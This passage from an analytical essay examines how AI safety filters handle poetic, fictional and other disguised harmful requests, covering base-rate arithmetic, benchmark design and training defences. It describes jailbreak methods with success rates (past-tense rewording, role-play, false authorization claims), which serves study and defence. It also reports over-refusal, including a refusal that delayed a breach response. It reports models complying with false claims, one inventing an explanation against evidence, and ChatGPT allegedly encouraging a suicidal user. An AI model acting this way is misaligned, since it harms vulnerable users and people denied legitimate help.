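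The remedies Gray seeks in her lawsuit would make this mistake routine. According to Courthouse News, she wants ChatGPT to end a conversation automatically when suicide or self-harm comes up, refuse all questions on the subject, and notify an emergency contact when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. The case for refusing is clear, since a firm refusal would have withheld the information that the Raines say their son received. Ending the conversation is harder to defend because it would cut off the widow, the novelist, and the person who has just managed to say something difficult for the first time.

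A model can decline to describe methods and still keep talking with the person. This protects someone at risk even if the model has misjudged them. The widow's poem doesn't need technical detail, and the novelist loses little without it, because a scene about a death seldom depends on its accuracy.

The model can also ask directly whether the person is thinking about suicide, as suicide-prevention training commonly teaches. Research has not found that the question puts the idea in someone's mind. With the widow, the model might ask in one plain sentence, without the poem's imagery, and help with the next verse if she says no. In *Working with suicidal mothers during the perinatal period*, mental health professionals stress that such questions depend on understanding the person's situation, building trust and watching for non-verbal signs. A chatbot may know the situation from earlier messages,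 but in a text conversation it can't see facial expressions or hear pauses.

According to the Raine complaint, ChatGPT raised the possibility that a question was either for a writer or personal, but also made clear that a writer would get detailed help. Asking in this way gives a person at risk a reason to lie. They have less to gain from lying if the model withholds methods regardless of their answer.

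Continuing with care can also be dangerous. A model that stays inside someone's metaphor may seem to understand them, and in the Gordon case ChatGPT allegedly used the metaphor to make death more attractive. Clinicians build trust so that a patient will accept treatment, whereas both complaints accuse ChatGPT of building it in ways that drew a lonely user further into the conversation. A caring reply should therefore guide the person towards other people, such as a friend, a doctor or, in the United States, the 988 crisis line, which anyone can call or text. Repeating the number isn't enough, since by OpenAI's own count ChatGPT pointed Adam Raine to help over 100 times before he died.

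The Raines say that ChatGPT refused to discuss self-harm when it launched in 2022, but that in May 2024 OpenAI instructed it to give users who raised the subject space to feel heard and not to leave the conversation. They regard the change as a way to keep people engaged. A clinician might advise something similar, provided the model reliably withholds methods and brings in other people. The Raines allege that ChatGPT did neither reliably.

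OpenAI (2025) said in an October document that it was routing sensitive conversations to models better suited to them. It said mental health experts had guided the changes, which help ChatGPT calm a conversation and direct people to crisis resources "when appropriate". The outcome depends heavily on how well the model judges when that is appropriate. A test made of single messages can't measure that judgment, because the widow and someone in danger may send the same poem and differ only in how they answer the model's follow-up questions.

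## Why not treat poetic or fictional form as a warning sign?

Literary form is probably weak evidence of a harmful purpose, and most people who write to a model in verse or fiction mean no harm. A safeguard that treated form as a warning sign would therefore refuse many harmless people for each harmful request it stopped. Those refusals can be justified when one harmful answer might kill thousands of people, but in those cases the subject of the request is a better reason for caution than its form.

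An AI system often can't determine a writer's purpose, so whether it should answer or refuse depends on how likely the request is to be harmful and how bad it would be to answer a harmful request or refuse a legitimate one.

### How much form changes the odds

Form affects that likelihood only if harmful and harmless requests come in verse at different rates. The likelihood ratio compares the two rates:

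likelihood ratio = share of harmful requests in verse ÷ share of harmless requests in verse

Multiplying the odds of harm among all requests by this ratio gives the odds of harm for a request in verse.

Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful. If 2% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones are in verse, the ratio of the two shares is one, and a poem is as likely to be harmful as any other request. If 10% of harmful requests are in verse and the harmless share stays at 2%, the ratio is five, and about 0.5% of poems are harmful. A filter that refused all verse would then refuse about 200 harmless poems for each harmful one. If the ratio were below one, verse would be slight evidence that a request is harmless.

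Jailbreak studies don't supply this ratio, because the experimenters decide how many harmful poems to send.

How strongly poetic or fictional form signals harm could also vary by subject. Perhaps very few harmless questions about nerve agents are written as riddles, so a riddle on that subject could be more suspicious than a plain question. This is the best argument for using form as evidence. But thriller writers also write about nerve agents, and the signal would probably weaken once a filter acted on it, because attackers could easily go back to prose, which poets could not do without giving up the poem.

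Some other features of a request are probably better warning signs than verse. In *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026), a filter easily blocked requests that told the model to disregard its earlier instructions, while requests that looked like historical questions or ordinary scenarios got through much more often. Few harmless users would tell a model to disregard its instructions, though the paper does not show that a filter could use such cues without rejecting harmless requests.

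Earlier detectors used warning signs badly. *InjecGuard* (2024) found that two guard models flagged a harmless sentence because it contained the word "ignore". *JavelinGuard* (2025) cites a public test set that labels a request about translating a historical novel as a jailbreak. The label has some basis, because the request tells the model to override previous requests, but what it asks for is harmless.

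### One harmful request in a thousand

The numbers in this example are invented. A service receives a million figurative requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

harmful requests flagged = 90% of 1,000 = 900

harmless requests flagged = 5% of 999,000 = 49,950

share of flagged requests that are harmful = 900 ÷ 50,850 = 1.8%

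A flag from the filter multiplies the odds that a request is harmful by 18. But harmless requests are so much more common that the filter still flags about 55 of them for each harmful one it flags. Ignoring this difference in frequency is called the base-rate fallacy.

If the filter wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless requests, it would flag 999 of them along with the same 900 harmful ones, and about 47% of its flags would be correct. Catching more harmful requests would help much less. If the filter caught all 1,000 but still wrongly flagged 5% of harmless requests, only about 2% of its flags would be correct.

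The result also depends heavily on the base rate, which no published study gives for figurative requests. The table shows what share of flagged requests would be harmful if the filter caught 90% of harmful requests:

| Share of requests that are harmful | 5% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 47% |
| 1% | 15% | 90% |
| 8% | 61% | 99% |
| 50% | 95% | 99.9% |

A test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts corresponds to the bottom row, where both filters look excellent. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict unethical behaviour by AI systems, uses 8% as a more realistic figure, taken from the rate of malicious user queries. At that rate, no model it tested had both reliable flags and few misses. In *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), which used model judges to look for hidden intentions in AI answers, the reliability of flags fell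 sharply when 5% of the answers had such intentions. Neither paper tested poems, but the same arithmetic applies to them.

Even with a good real filter, most flagged requests would be harmless at the lowest base rate. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, asked general-purpose models to label requests as harmful or benign. GPT-4 did best, catching about 87% of harmful requests and wrongly flagging 1.5% of harmless ones. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, only about 5% of the requests it flagged would be harmful. Newer models may do better, but they would need a far lower false-alarm rate to raise that share much.

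### When a needless refusal is worth it

A filter that is usually wrong can still be worth having. Let p be the chance that a request is harmful, and let R be how many times worse a harmful answer is than a needless refusal. Refusing does less expected damage than answering when:

p > 1 ÷ (1 + R)

The table applies this rule to the invented service, first to poems that the filter with 5% false alarms has flagged, then to all poems:

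| R | Refuse if the chance of harm exceeds | Refuse flagged poems (1.8%)? | Refuse all poems (0.1%)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | No | No |
| 100 | 1% | Yes | No |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | Yes | Yes |

For a request to write an insult, R might be below 10, and the service should answer even the flagged poems. For a request that could help someone start an epidemic, R could be in the millions. Mariaccia and colleagues argue that in high-stakes settings, missing harmful content is worse than raising an occasional false alarm. Their argument can hold even when false alarms are common, if one successful jailbreak could be catastrophic.

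This reasoning, though, supports being strict about the subject and gives little support for being strict about verse. If R is high enough to justify refusing every poem about growing a dangerous pathogen, it also justifies refusing a plain question that is equally likely to be harmful. Form would change the decision only when the plain question fell just below the threshold for refusal and putting it in verse made harm likely enough to cross it.

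Models can already be stricter about some subjects than others. In the humanities benchmark by Galisai and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 gave no unsafe answers to requests about weapons, but it gave unsafe answers to 26.3% of requests in the "cyber offence" category, which here covers privacy and intellectual property violations. The benchmark describes no harmless controls, so we can't tell how many harmless literary requests about weapons the model would have refused.

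R is easy to overestimate because a refusal prevents harm only if the answer would have contained useful operational detail that the person couldn't easily get elsewhere. Needless refusals can also do more harm than blocking a story. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, reports that during a breach at Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's main cloud model refused to analyse forensic data, which delayed the response and made the attack harder to stop.

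A service can also refuse fewer harmless requests by running a second check on flagged requests before refusing them. If a second filter with the same error rates examined the 50,850 flagged requests, it would flag 810 harmful and about 2,500 harmless ones, so about a quarter of the requests it flagged would be harmful. This assumes that the two filters make unrelated mistakes. If both react to violent imagery, the second will mostly repeat the first's errors.

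### What attackers write

The best recent evidence on real attackers suggests they mostly write plain prose. Cisco Talos' *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (2026) analyses prompt logs from machines running AI tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Attackers had exposed the logs online by mistake, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

The researchers found that most of the time, the attacker claimed to be allowed to do the work, and the model complied. They found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks. Many attackers said they owned the target. Others described the work as a bug bounty, in which companies pay outsiders to find flaws, or as a capture-the-flag contest, in which people practise hacking on machines set up for it. Some split a task into innocent-looking parts or saved a claim of authorization in the assistant's memory.

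One operator was mass-mailing old addresses to find out which still worked. The model objected that the messages implied a relationship with the recipients that might not exist. The operator then claimed that the addresses belonged to former users of their own site. The model dropped its objection and even invented an explanation for evidence that contradicted the claim, though the exchange involved no metaphor or story.

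The report doesn't mention verse, but a few attackers used personas, which come closer to fictional framing. One told an AI agent it was "Alex", a criminal hacker. The model still resisted, and the attacker switched to an uncensored model that did the work. A false capture-the-flag claim is also a kind of fiction, because it presents a real target as part of a game. One operator made this claim while apparently targeting live services, including surveillance cameras. A filter for literary language would miss such claims because their wording is ordinary.

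Sysdig, another security company, reports that attackers present requests for attack code as part of contests or research. Refusing everyone who makes such a claim would turn away legitimate users, as refusing poets would. Nick Biasini of Cisco Talos told Axios that the models are "in a tough spot" because they also have to serve people who look for vulnerabilities for a living.

We can't calculate a likelihood ratio from this evidence. Cisco Talos doesn't count how often each method appeared, and the logs come only from cybercriminals careless enough to expose them. More careful attackers may disguise their requests more, and someone seeking help with fraud or harassment may write differently from someone using a coding tool.

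Other sources show that some people do use literary and theatrical disguises. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) examined about 16,850 adversarial prompts from public chat logs and found tactics based on writing genre and humour, among many others. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) analysed a red-teaming challenge in which participants tried to break a model's safeguards. Role-play was the most frequent part of combined attacks, appearing 331 times, mostly in a form the paper calls "Virtual AI".

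Attackers may also copy methods that work. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) found that role-play and template attacks were among the most effective it tested, so someone whose plain claims of permission fail has a reason to try them. If models get better at questioning such claims but stay weak against verse, the share of harmful requests written in verse could rise.

Even a deliberate jailbreak doesn't always have a harmful purpose. Many respondents in the survey *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) had jailbroken a chatbot to explore its limits, to entertain themselves or to get information it had refused to give. Counting them all as attackers would overstate how strongly verse indicates harm.

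### A test that includes harmless poems

Because refusing everything gives an attack success rate of zero, a developer who compared two safeguards only on harmful literary prompts, such as those in the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, could pick the one that was worse for nearly everyone. The scores below are invented and show the share of requests each system refuses in the four combinations of form and purpose:

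| Requests | System A refuses | System B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, plain | 98% | 97% |
| Harmful, verse | 95% | 85% |
| Harmless, plain | 2% | 2% |
| Harmless, verse | 60% | 3% |

On harmful verse alone, System A does better, with an attack success rate of 5% compared with 15% for System B. System B does better once the test includes harmless verse. Its average error rate across the four rows is about 6%, compared with about 17% for System A.

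That average treats all four rows as equally important, which they may not be. If the million figurative requests from the earlier example were all in verse, System A would stop 100 more harmful requests than System B but refuse about 569,000 more harmless ones. System A would be the better choice only if a harmful answer were more than about 5,700 times as bad as a needless refusal.

Real detectors can differ just as sharply. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compared two classifiers built to spot prompt injection (instructions planted in text to hijack a model). Deepset's classifier caught 99.8% of attacks but wrongly flagged 82.4% of harmless text. ProtectAI's wrongly flagged only 4.2% of harmless text but caught none of the directly harmful requests. Deepset's would score far higher on a test that measured only detection, but its flag raises the odds that a text is an attack by a factor of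 only about 1.2.

Mariaccia and colleagues designed their benchmark, BELLS, to avoid rewarding indiscriminate flagging. Half the score depends on avoiding false alarms, and the other half depends on catching harmful requests, split between plain and jailbreak forms. A filter that flags everything scores 0.5 out of 1, as does one that flags nothing.

But Mariaccia and colleagues measure false alarms only on plain harmless requests. They left harmless requests in jailbreak form out of the score because they consider such requests ambiguous. Leaving them out is reasonable when the prompt orders the model to abandon its rules, but it would be a serious omission in a test of verse or fiction, where harmless requests are the norm.

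A filter called LLM Guard caught about 80% of harmful requests in jailbreak form and almost none in plain form, so it was evidently reacting to form. (The paper's main table appears to have these two column headings swapped, judging by its breakdown of plain requests.) Its false-alarm rate was still 0.0% because the score included only plain harmless requests. It received a score of 0.70, although the paper also reports that it was poor at telling harmless requests from harmful ones when both were in jailbreak form.

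A fair test of literary requests would therefore need harmful and harmless items, matched as closely as possible, each in both literary and plain form. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) shows one way to match them. It keeps the same framing, a novelist who wants a realistic chapter, and changes the chapter's subject. In one harmless version, characters discuss how to get home without driving drunk. If a system refuses that chapter but answers the same question in plain prose, the framing probably caused the refusal.

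Training datasets with all four combinations already exist. *WildTeaming at Scale* released one with 262,000 prompts and responses. But many harmless items in such sets imitate jailbreaks and don't resemble what writers send. In one example from *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025), a question about getting to the point in meetings becomes a tale about an intergalactic negotiator and a fear of passing time. A test should also include harmless poems and scenes by people who wanted help with them.

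The false alarm rate can depend heavily on which harmless items are tested. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, a model judge given one set of instructions wrongly flagged 18.9% of harmless items in the main comparison but 91.1% of one collection of harmless emails. A filter that does well on limericks might do badly on war poetry, so testers should report results for each separately.

They should also report refusals of harmless requests separately from answers to harmful ones. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) combines the two into one error rate for XSTest, weighted by the test's 250 harmless and 200 harmful prompts. Needless refusals therefore get 56% of the weight only because the test has more harmless prompts. With separate figures, a developer can weight the two errors by how common harmful requests are on its own service and how serious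 each error is there.

Testers would need many more harmless poems than harmful ones to measure a low false-alarm rate. If a system answered all of 250 harmless poems, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2%. At that rate, if one request in 1,000 were harmful and the system caught 90% of those, about 93% of its flags would be wrong. Testers could conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% only if the system answered about 3,000 harmless poems without refusing any.

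## Does safety training on some forms protect against others?

Safety training on some forms sometimes protects against others, but not reliably. A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests in one form usually refuses new requests in that form. Its protection against unfamiliar forms ranges from very good to almost none. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused nearly all the direct requests in one test set, but answered more than half when researchers put them in the past tense.

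Training that closes such a gap can also make a model refuse harmless requests written in the same form. One model whose safety training used only harmful examples refused 54% of harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks. A version also trained on harmless examples refused under 2%.

### What counts as a new request

A defence generalizes if it works on requests that differ from its training examples. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse limericks that ask how to break into a house. If the model refuses a new limerick that asks this, it has generalized to a new example of a known form. If it refuses a short story that asks for the same help, it has generalized to a new form. A limerick that asks how to forge a passport would test whether it generalizes to a new harm.

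A low attack success rate on new prompts therefore means little unless we know how they differed from the training prompts. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), for example, describes training on jailbreak versions of 100 harmful requests and testing on 100 other requests in the same format. A test like this can't show how the model would handle a different format.

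Mistaken refusals can generalize too. If every limerick in the training data is harmful, the model may learn to refuse limericks.

### A change of tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, tested a small change of form. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each of 100 harmful requests as a question about the past, up to 20 times, and counted an attack as successful if any attempt got an unsafe answer. With GPT-4 as the judge, the success rate rose from 1% to 88% for GPT-4o, from 0% to 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 0% to 27% for Llama 3 8B.

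Allowing 20 attempts makes the effect look larger, but GPT-4o answered 57% of requests on the first attempt. The measured rate also depends on the judge. With Llama 3 70B as judge, the 20-attempt rate for the same attack on GPT-4o was 65%.

A question about the past isn't quite the same request, since a historian might ask it, and a model could reasonably treat it more leniently. The future tense had a weaker effect, raising the rate to 61% for GPT-4o but only to 5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that models may treat past events as more benign, or that safety training may include more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events.

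They also point to earlier research in which refusal training in English carried over to other languages. They hypothesize that a model represents the same sentence similarly in two languages but has to represent two tenses differently. They did not test this, but it fits the small effect that Zhou and colleagues found for Chinese translation. It also suggests that people can't reliably predict whether safety training will cover a form from how different it looks to them.

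Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tried to repair the gap. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests and tested it on the other 50. They mixed these refusals with different amounts of ordinary conversation and measured over-refusal on 100 borderline but harmless requests:

| Refusals as a share of the training data | Past-tense attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
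|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

A few hundred examples were enough to close the gap, but the cheapest mix that closed it completely also made the model refuse about one in five borderline requests. Every mix contained the same number of refusal examples, so the rise in over-refusal came from including less ordinary conversation alongside them.

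This experiment shows that the retraining generalized to new requests in the same form, but not whether it also made the model safer against other forms, such as the future tense. The harmless requests matched the harmful ones in topic, but the authors don't mention putting them in the past tense. If the model had learned to refuse questions about the past, the test could have missed it.

In *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, Kim, Park and Choi (2026) trained a small Llama model to refuse harmful requests with three kinds of unusual phrasing, then tested it on six others. The model clearly improved on only one of the six and got worse on most of the rest. They also report that the training failed to carry over to other harmful subjects.

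### Adding harmless requests in the same form

*WildTeaming at Scale* tackled both problems by training on harmful and harmless requests, each in both plain and adversarial form. Adversarial requests here are those that use tactics found in real jailbreak attempts. GPT-4 wrote the plain harmful requests, and also plain harmless ones that used similar words or touched on sensitive topics. The researchers then applied the same jailbreak tactics to both groups.

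If every role-play in the training data ends in a refusal, a model can learn to refuse all role-play, whatever the user wants. Including harmless role-plays that end in an answer discourages this. If they make up half the role-plays, refusing every one is wrong half the time. Refusing any request with alarming words also works badly, because the harmless requests contain some of those words. The best way to separate harmful requests from harmless ones is then by what they ask for.

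The team trained versions of Llama 2 7B on 300,000 ordinary instructions plus different selections of safety examples. The figures are percentages of test requests:

| Safety examples in training | Plain harmful requests answered | Adversarial harmful requests answered | Adversarial harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 71.0 | 0.8 |
| Plain only | 1.9 | 57.5 | 1.2 |
| Adversarial only | 20.8 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
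| Harmful only, both forms | 5.7 | 0.2 | 54.4 |
| All four kinds | 3.1 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

Training on plain requests almost eliminated unsafe answers to plain requests but did little to reduce unsafe answers to adversarial ones. Training on adversarial requests transferred better, cutting unsafe answers to plain requests by about two-thirds. A developer who trained and tested only on plain requests would have thought this model very safe.

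The model trained only on harmful examples was the safest against adversarial requests, but it refused more than half of the harmless requests written in the same form. XSTest, the usual over-refusal test, would not have revealed this because its harmless questions are in plain form. That model refused 10.0% of them, and the model trained on all four kinds of examples refused 8.8%.

The adversarial test items came from the same process as the training data, so the 1.7% result is for new examples of known forms. The "Do Anything Now" jailbreak templates, written by internet users, come closer to testing new forms. The model with no safety examples answered 66.0% of these, the plain-only model 43.7%, the harmful-only model 36.7%, and the model trained on all four kinds 14.0%. Adding harmless examples therefore seems to have improved protection against outside jailbreaks as well as reducing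 over-refusal. This may be because a model that has learned to look for the purpose of a request depends less on recognising a particular disguise.

The templates may share tactics with the training data, though, since both came from what users had tried. The test of harmless adversarial requests also had only 250 items. The same method could work for literature, but the developer would need harmless poems as well as harmful ones.

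### How training examples word a refusal

A model can also learn a shortcut from the refusals themselves. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, September 2026) divided a typical refusal into a stock phrase, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and an explanation of what is wrong with the request. The study trained four small base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples, and varied only the wording of the safety examples.

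The table shows results for two of the models. The harmless questions come from XSTest, and partial or overly cautious answers count as refusals. The harmful requests come from the MaliciousInstruct test set.

| Safety examples | Llama 3.1 8B: harmless refused | Llama 3.1 8B: harmful answered | Mistral 7B: harmless refused | Mistral 7B: harmful answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase and explanation | 61% | 2% | 51% | 0% |
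| Explanation only | 29% | 6% | 25% | 6% |
| Explanation that names the requested act | 20% | 5% | 17% | 8% |

Leaving out the stock phrase halved the false refusals. Kim and Kim describe safety as comparable, which is fair for the jailbreak tests below but slightly overstated here, because an increase from 0% to 8% could outweigh a large drop in false refusals if the harm were serious enough.

Their explanation is that a model which always starts a refusal the same way learns to link that opening to particular words in the request. They tested this by adding the stock phrase only to training examples that contained a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless "shoot" questions, down from 88%, while its answer rate for most of the other test words hardly changed. Even when every explanation began with "Thank you for asking!" instead of a refusal, the Llama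 model still refused 56% of the harmless questions.

Idioms and metaphors often use violent words, so this habit would be a problem for people who write figuratively. But Kim and Kim tested plain questions, so we don't know how much their change would help with a harmless poem.

Their models were also tested on unfamiliar forms. The Llama model trained on explanations gave harmful answers to 17% of the adversarial requests from *WildTeaming at Scale*, compared with 19% for the version with stock phrases, so fewer false refusals didn't mean weaker protection against these jailbreaks. Both rates are far below the 57.5% that the older Llama 2 model reached after training on plain requests. Transfer from plain to adversarial form may be better in newer models, but the gap is hard to interpret because the studies used different judges and training data.

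### Reasoning about a written policy

Another approach is to train a model to reason about the developer's policy before it answers. Typically, the developer gives a model the policy and a request, has it write out how the rules apply, and keeps the examples that reach the right decision. The developer then trains the model on those examples with the policy text removed, so that it learns to recall the relevant rule.

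Training a model to apply a policy could help with unfamiliar forms because a policy describes harms, and the same rule covers a question in prose or verse. The model still has to work out what a question in verse means and apply the rule correctly.

OpenAI's o1 models, released in 2024, had safety training of this kind, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried the past-tense attack on them. With GPT-4 as the judge, the attack succeeded within 20 attempts on 84% of requests to o1-mini and 78% of requests to o1-preview, compared with 3% and 2% for the direct requests. The attack's success rate was 50% on both models when Llama 3 70B was the judge.

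In summaries of their reasoning, the models often recognised that a request might be harmful, then decided that a historical question was acceptable. They applied the rule too leniently even though the change of form hadn't misled them. Many of the answers gave general information instead of a full recipe, so the success rate overstates how useful they were to an attacker. Reasoning before answering may have helped to limit the harm in some of these cases.

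The o1 models' input filters had much the same weakness as the models, blocking 78% of the present-tense requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion give no over-refusal rate for o1. Their results show that in 2024, reasoning about a policy didn't guarantee that safety training would transfer to a new form, but the results are weak evidence about current models, which reason much better.

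### Training that acts on internal representations

Some methods train a model's internal activity as well as, or instead of, its answers. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) summarises two earlier examples. "Circuit breakers" redirect the internal activity that leads to harmful output. Latent adversarial training disturbs internal activity directly during training and teaches the model to behave safely anyway. The main attraction of both methods is that they don't need an example of every possible disguise.

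Irpan and colleagues compared training on answers with training on activations. They started with pairs of prompts, each a harmful request and a jailbreak version of it, and kept the pairs where the model refused the original request but answered the jailbreak version. This left 830 to 1,330 examples, depending on the model.

Output consistency training teaches the model to give the jailbreak version the same answer it gave to the plain request. Activation consistency training tries to make the model process both prompts alike, by minimising this quantity:

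loss = average of (activation on the jailbreak version − original activation on the plain request)²

The average covers every layer of the network, but only the tokens at the end that both prompts share. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash in percent. The harmful requests came from ClearHarm and WildGuardTest, and WildJailbreak is the dataset from *WildTeaming at Scale*.

| Test | Before training | Output training | Activation training |
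|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, ClearHarm | 67.8 | 2.9 | 52.2 |
| Unsafe answers, WildGuardTest | 47.2 | 8.4 | 24.0 |
| Harmless requests refused, XSTest | 10.5 | 22.1 | 18.6 |
| Harmless requests refused, WildJailbreak | 1.9 | 26.9 | 4.8 |

Output training stopped far more jailbreaks than activation training, but the model then refused about a quarter of the harmless requests in adversarial form. Activation training led to far fewer of these refusals but left many jailbreaks working. Output training's effect on refusals of harmless requests also varied between models. For Gemma 3 27B, output training cut unsafe answers on ClearHarm from 76.4% to 11.0% and left refusals on XSTest unchanged at 7.0%.

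Irpan and colleagues left out harmless examples so that they could compare the methods in isolation. They expect that adding some would reduce the over-refusal, and the results in *WildTeaming at Scale* suggest they are right. The over-refusal tests had only 86 and 105 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little.

The study tested the models on some kinds of jailbreak that were used in training and some that weren't, but it reports only the combined rate. It therefore doesn't settle how well either method transfers to new forms.

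Activation training would also be hard to apply to verse, because it relies on text that the plain request and the jailbreak share. Many jailbreaks add text around the harmful question but leave the question intact. A poem usually replaces the question's words, so it might share only the marker that ends the prompt, which would leave the method almost nothing to compare. Output training, however, needs only a poem and a prose request with the same meaning.

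*AttentionSwitch* (2026), from November 2026, reports a much better result on unseen attacks. This method learns which of a model's attention heads to adjust, and by how much. The researchers trained it separately on plain harmful requests, on jailbreaks that people had written, and on jailbreaks with text that an optimization program had found:

| Harmful examples in training | Attacks rejected | Over-refusal rate |
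|---|---|---|
| Plain requests only | 96.4% | 10.3% |
| Human-written jailbreaks only | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Machine-optimized jailbreaks only | 97.2% | 11.4% |
| All three | 96.6% | 10.1% |

The version trained on plain requests did about as well as the version trained on all three kinds. This is the best evidence here that a defence can work against disguises missing from its training. By contrast, plain-only training in 2024 left 57.5% of answers unsafe. But the new rates are averages over several attacks, so they could hide a weak result on one attack. Machine-optimized jailbreaks also usually add text to a plainly worded request, as do many human-written ones. A model that can find the request inside such a prompt might still miss a request written entirely in metaphor.

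Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) come a little closer to testing fiction in *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*. Their filter checks the probabilities a model assigns to possible first words of its answer, which a harmful request shifts in a recognisable way, even for words unrelated to refusal. They identified the pattern from ordinary harmful and harmless requests, then tested the filter on five kinds of jailbreak, including one that nests a request inside layers of fiction. Across six models, average compliance with the five attacks was at or near the lowest of the defences compared.

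The fictional attack used a single fixed template, however, so it is weak evidence about stories in general. The main over-refusal tests used exam questions, school mathematics and general instructions, so a filter could do well on all of them and still block a crime novelist's requests.

Internal methods can work on figurative requests only if the model represents the harm. As described earlier, some disguises suppress the internal signal of harmfulness and others leave it intact, and we don't know whether a poem suppresses it.

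### From verse to stories

The Icaro Lab studies tested the same models on several literary forms. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave unsafe answers to 0.6% of the benchmark requests that Bisconti and colleagues had converted to verse, and to 33% of the tales. One possible explanation is that Haiku's safety training covered verse but did not carry over to fiction, though these rates alone don't establish that.

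The two figures aren't comparable enough for that, because the tales came with an analysis task, already contained the harmful material, and covered different subjects from the verse. Subject alone can make a large difference. In the humanities benchmark by Galisai and colleagues, Haiku's rate ranged from about 7% for child sexual exploitation to 38% for defamation.

The 20 handmade poems allow a closer comparison with the tales, because they covered the same four subjects and the same three model judges labelled the answers. The model Haiku gave unsafe answers to two of the 20 poems (10%) and about 13 of the 40 tales. (The introduction to the tales paper gives Haiku's rate as 35%, which would be 14.) The slightly stricter rubric for the tales shouldn't have widened the gap. But with so few prompts, chance could account for some of it, and the analysis task could account for more of it.

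The converted verse can also be compared with the humanities prompts, because a language model rewrote both from the same benchmark. Haiku's rates were 0.6% for the verse and 25.5% for the humanities prompts. But two of the three judges had changed, and the stricter judging and added interpretation tasks described earlier could explain part of the gap.

Both comparisons show the same pattern, and Bisconti and colleagues report a similar loss of resistance for the GPT-5 models, which had also done well against verse. Those models still ranked among the safest on the tales, so some of their resistance may carry over from one form to another, or they may be more cautious with any strange prompt. The studies didn't include harmless poems or tales, so their results can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

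These studies don't test the effect of training on verse, because they don't establish whether any of the models had been trained to refuse harmful poems. Haiku's training, for example, might have included thousands of them or none.

A direct test would train a model on harmful and harmless verse and then measure its answers to harmful and harmless prose fiction. No published study appears to have done this. In the nearest experiment, by Xiao and colleagues, training on harmless requests for poems made models more willing to answer harmful ones. That loss of safety was tied to one style, but refusals learned from poems might spread more widely, to both harmful and harmless stories.

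## Can a system work out what a figurative request is for?

A capable model can often work out what a poem or story is asking for and can estimate what most people would do with the answer, but it can't observe what the sender privately wants. Several designs add a step that identifies the underlying request before the user gets an answer. In tests from 2024, the better designs stopped most of the jailbreaks researchers tried. Those tests included an attack built on fiction but none in verse, and part of the improvement seems to have come from something other than understanding the request.

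### Content, likely use and private aim

The word "intent" can refer to the content a request asks for, the use its answer would most plausibly serve, or the sender's private aim. A system has different evidence for each:

| Meaning of "intent" | In the poem about the baker | Evidence available to the system |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The method for a layered cake | The words, once it has interpreted them |
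| Likely use | Baking a cake | An estimate, from the content and from who usually asks for it |
| Private aim | A birthday, or cheating in a baking contest | Only clues, such as what the sender says about it |

A system can decide how to handle many requests from their content alone. It does not need to know why someone wants a cake recipe, and a working method for making a nerve agent is dangerous enough to withhold from everyone. The likely use matters for requests between these extremes, such as a question about which tools would cut down a stop sign, where road crews and thieves need the same answer.

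Metaphor mainly hides the content of a request. After decoding a poem, a system has roughly the same doubts about the person's aim and how they will use the answer as it would if they had asked in plain prose. Perfect decoding could therefore reduce a model's rate of unsafe answers for verse to its rate for prose, but not below that.

### Restating the request in plain prose

In the most direct design, one model rewrites the request in plain language and the main model receives only the rewrite. For the baker poem, the rewriter might produce "How do I make a layered cake?", and the main model would answer that without seeing the poem. The rewrite is meant to remove the disguise so that ordinary safety training is effective.

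Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, tested restatement against their own method, which guesses the request from a draft answer. They used 50 harmful requests and several attacks. One attack rewords a request to make it persuasive. Another is a program that keeps revising a request until it works, and in the rows marked "adaptive" the program could try its revisions on the defended system. The figures are attack success rates in percent:

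| Attack and model | No defence | Plain restatement | Guess from draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive rewording, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92 | 62 | 30 |
| Revising program, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64 | 22 | 12 |
| Same, adaptive, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64 | 36 | 24 |
| Same, adaptive, Llama 2 13B | 36 | 46 | 6 |
| Same, adaptive, Vicuna 13B | 92 | 96 | 44 |

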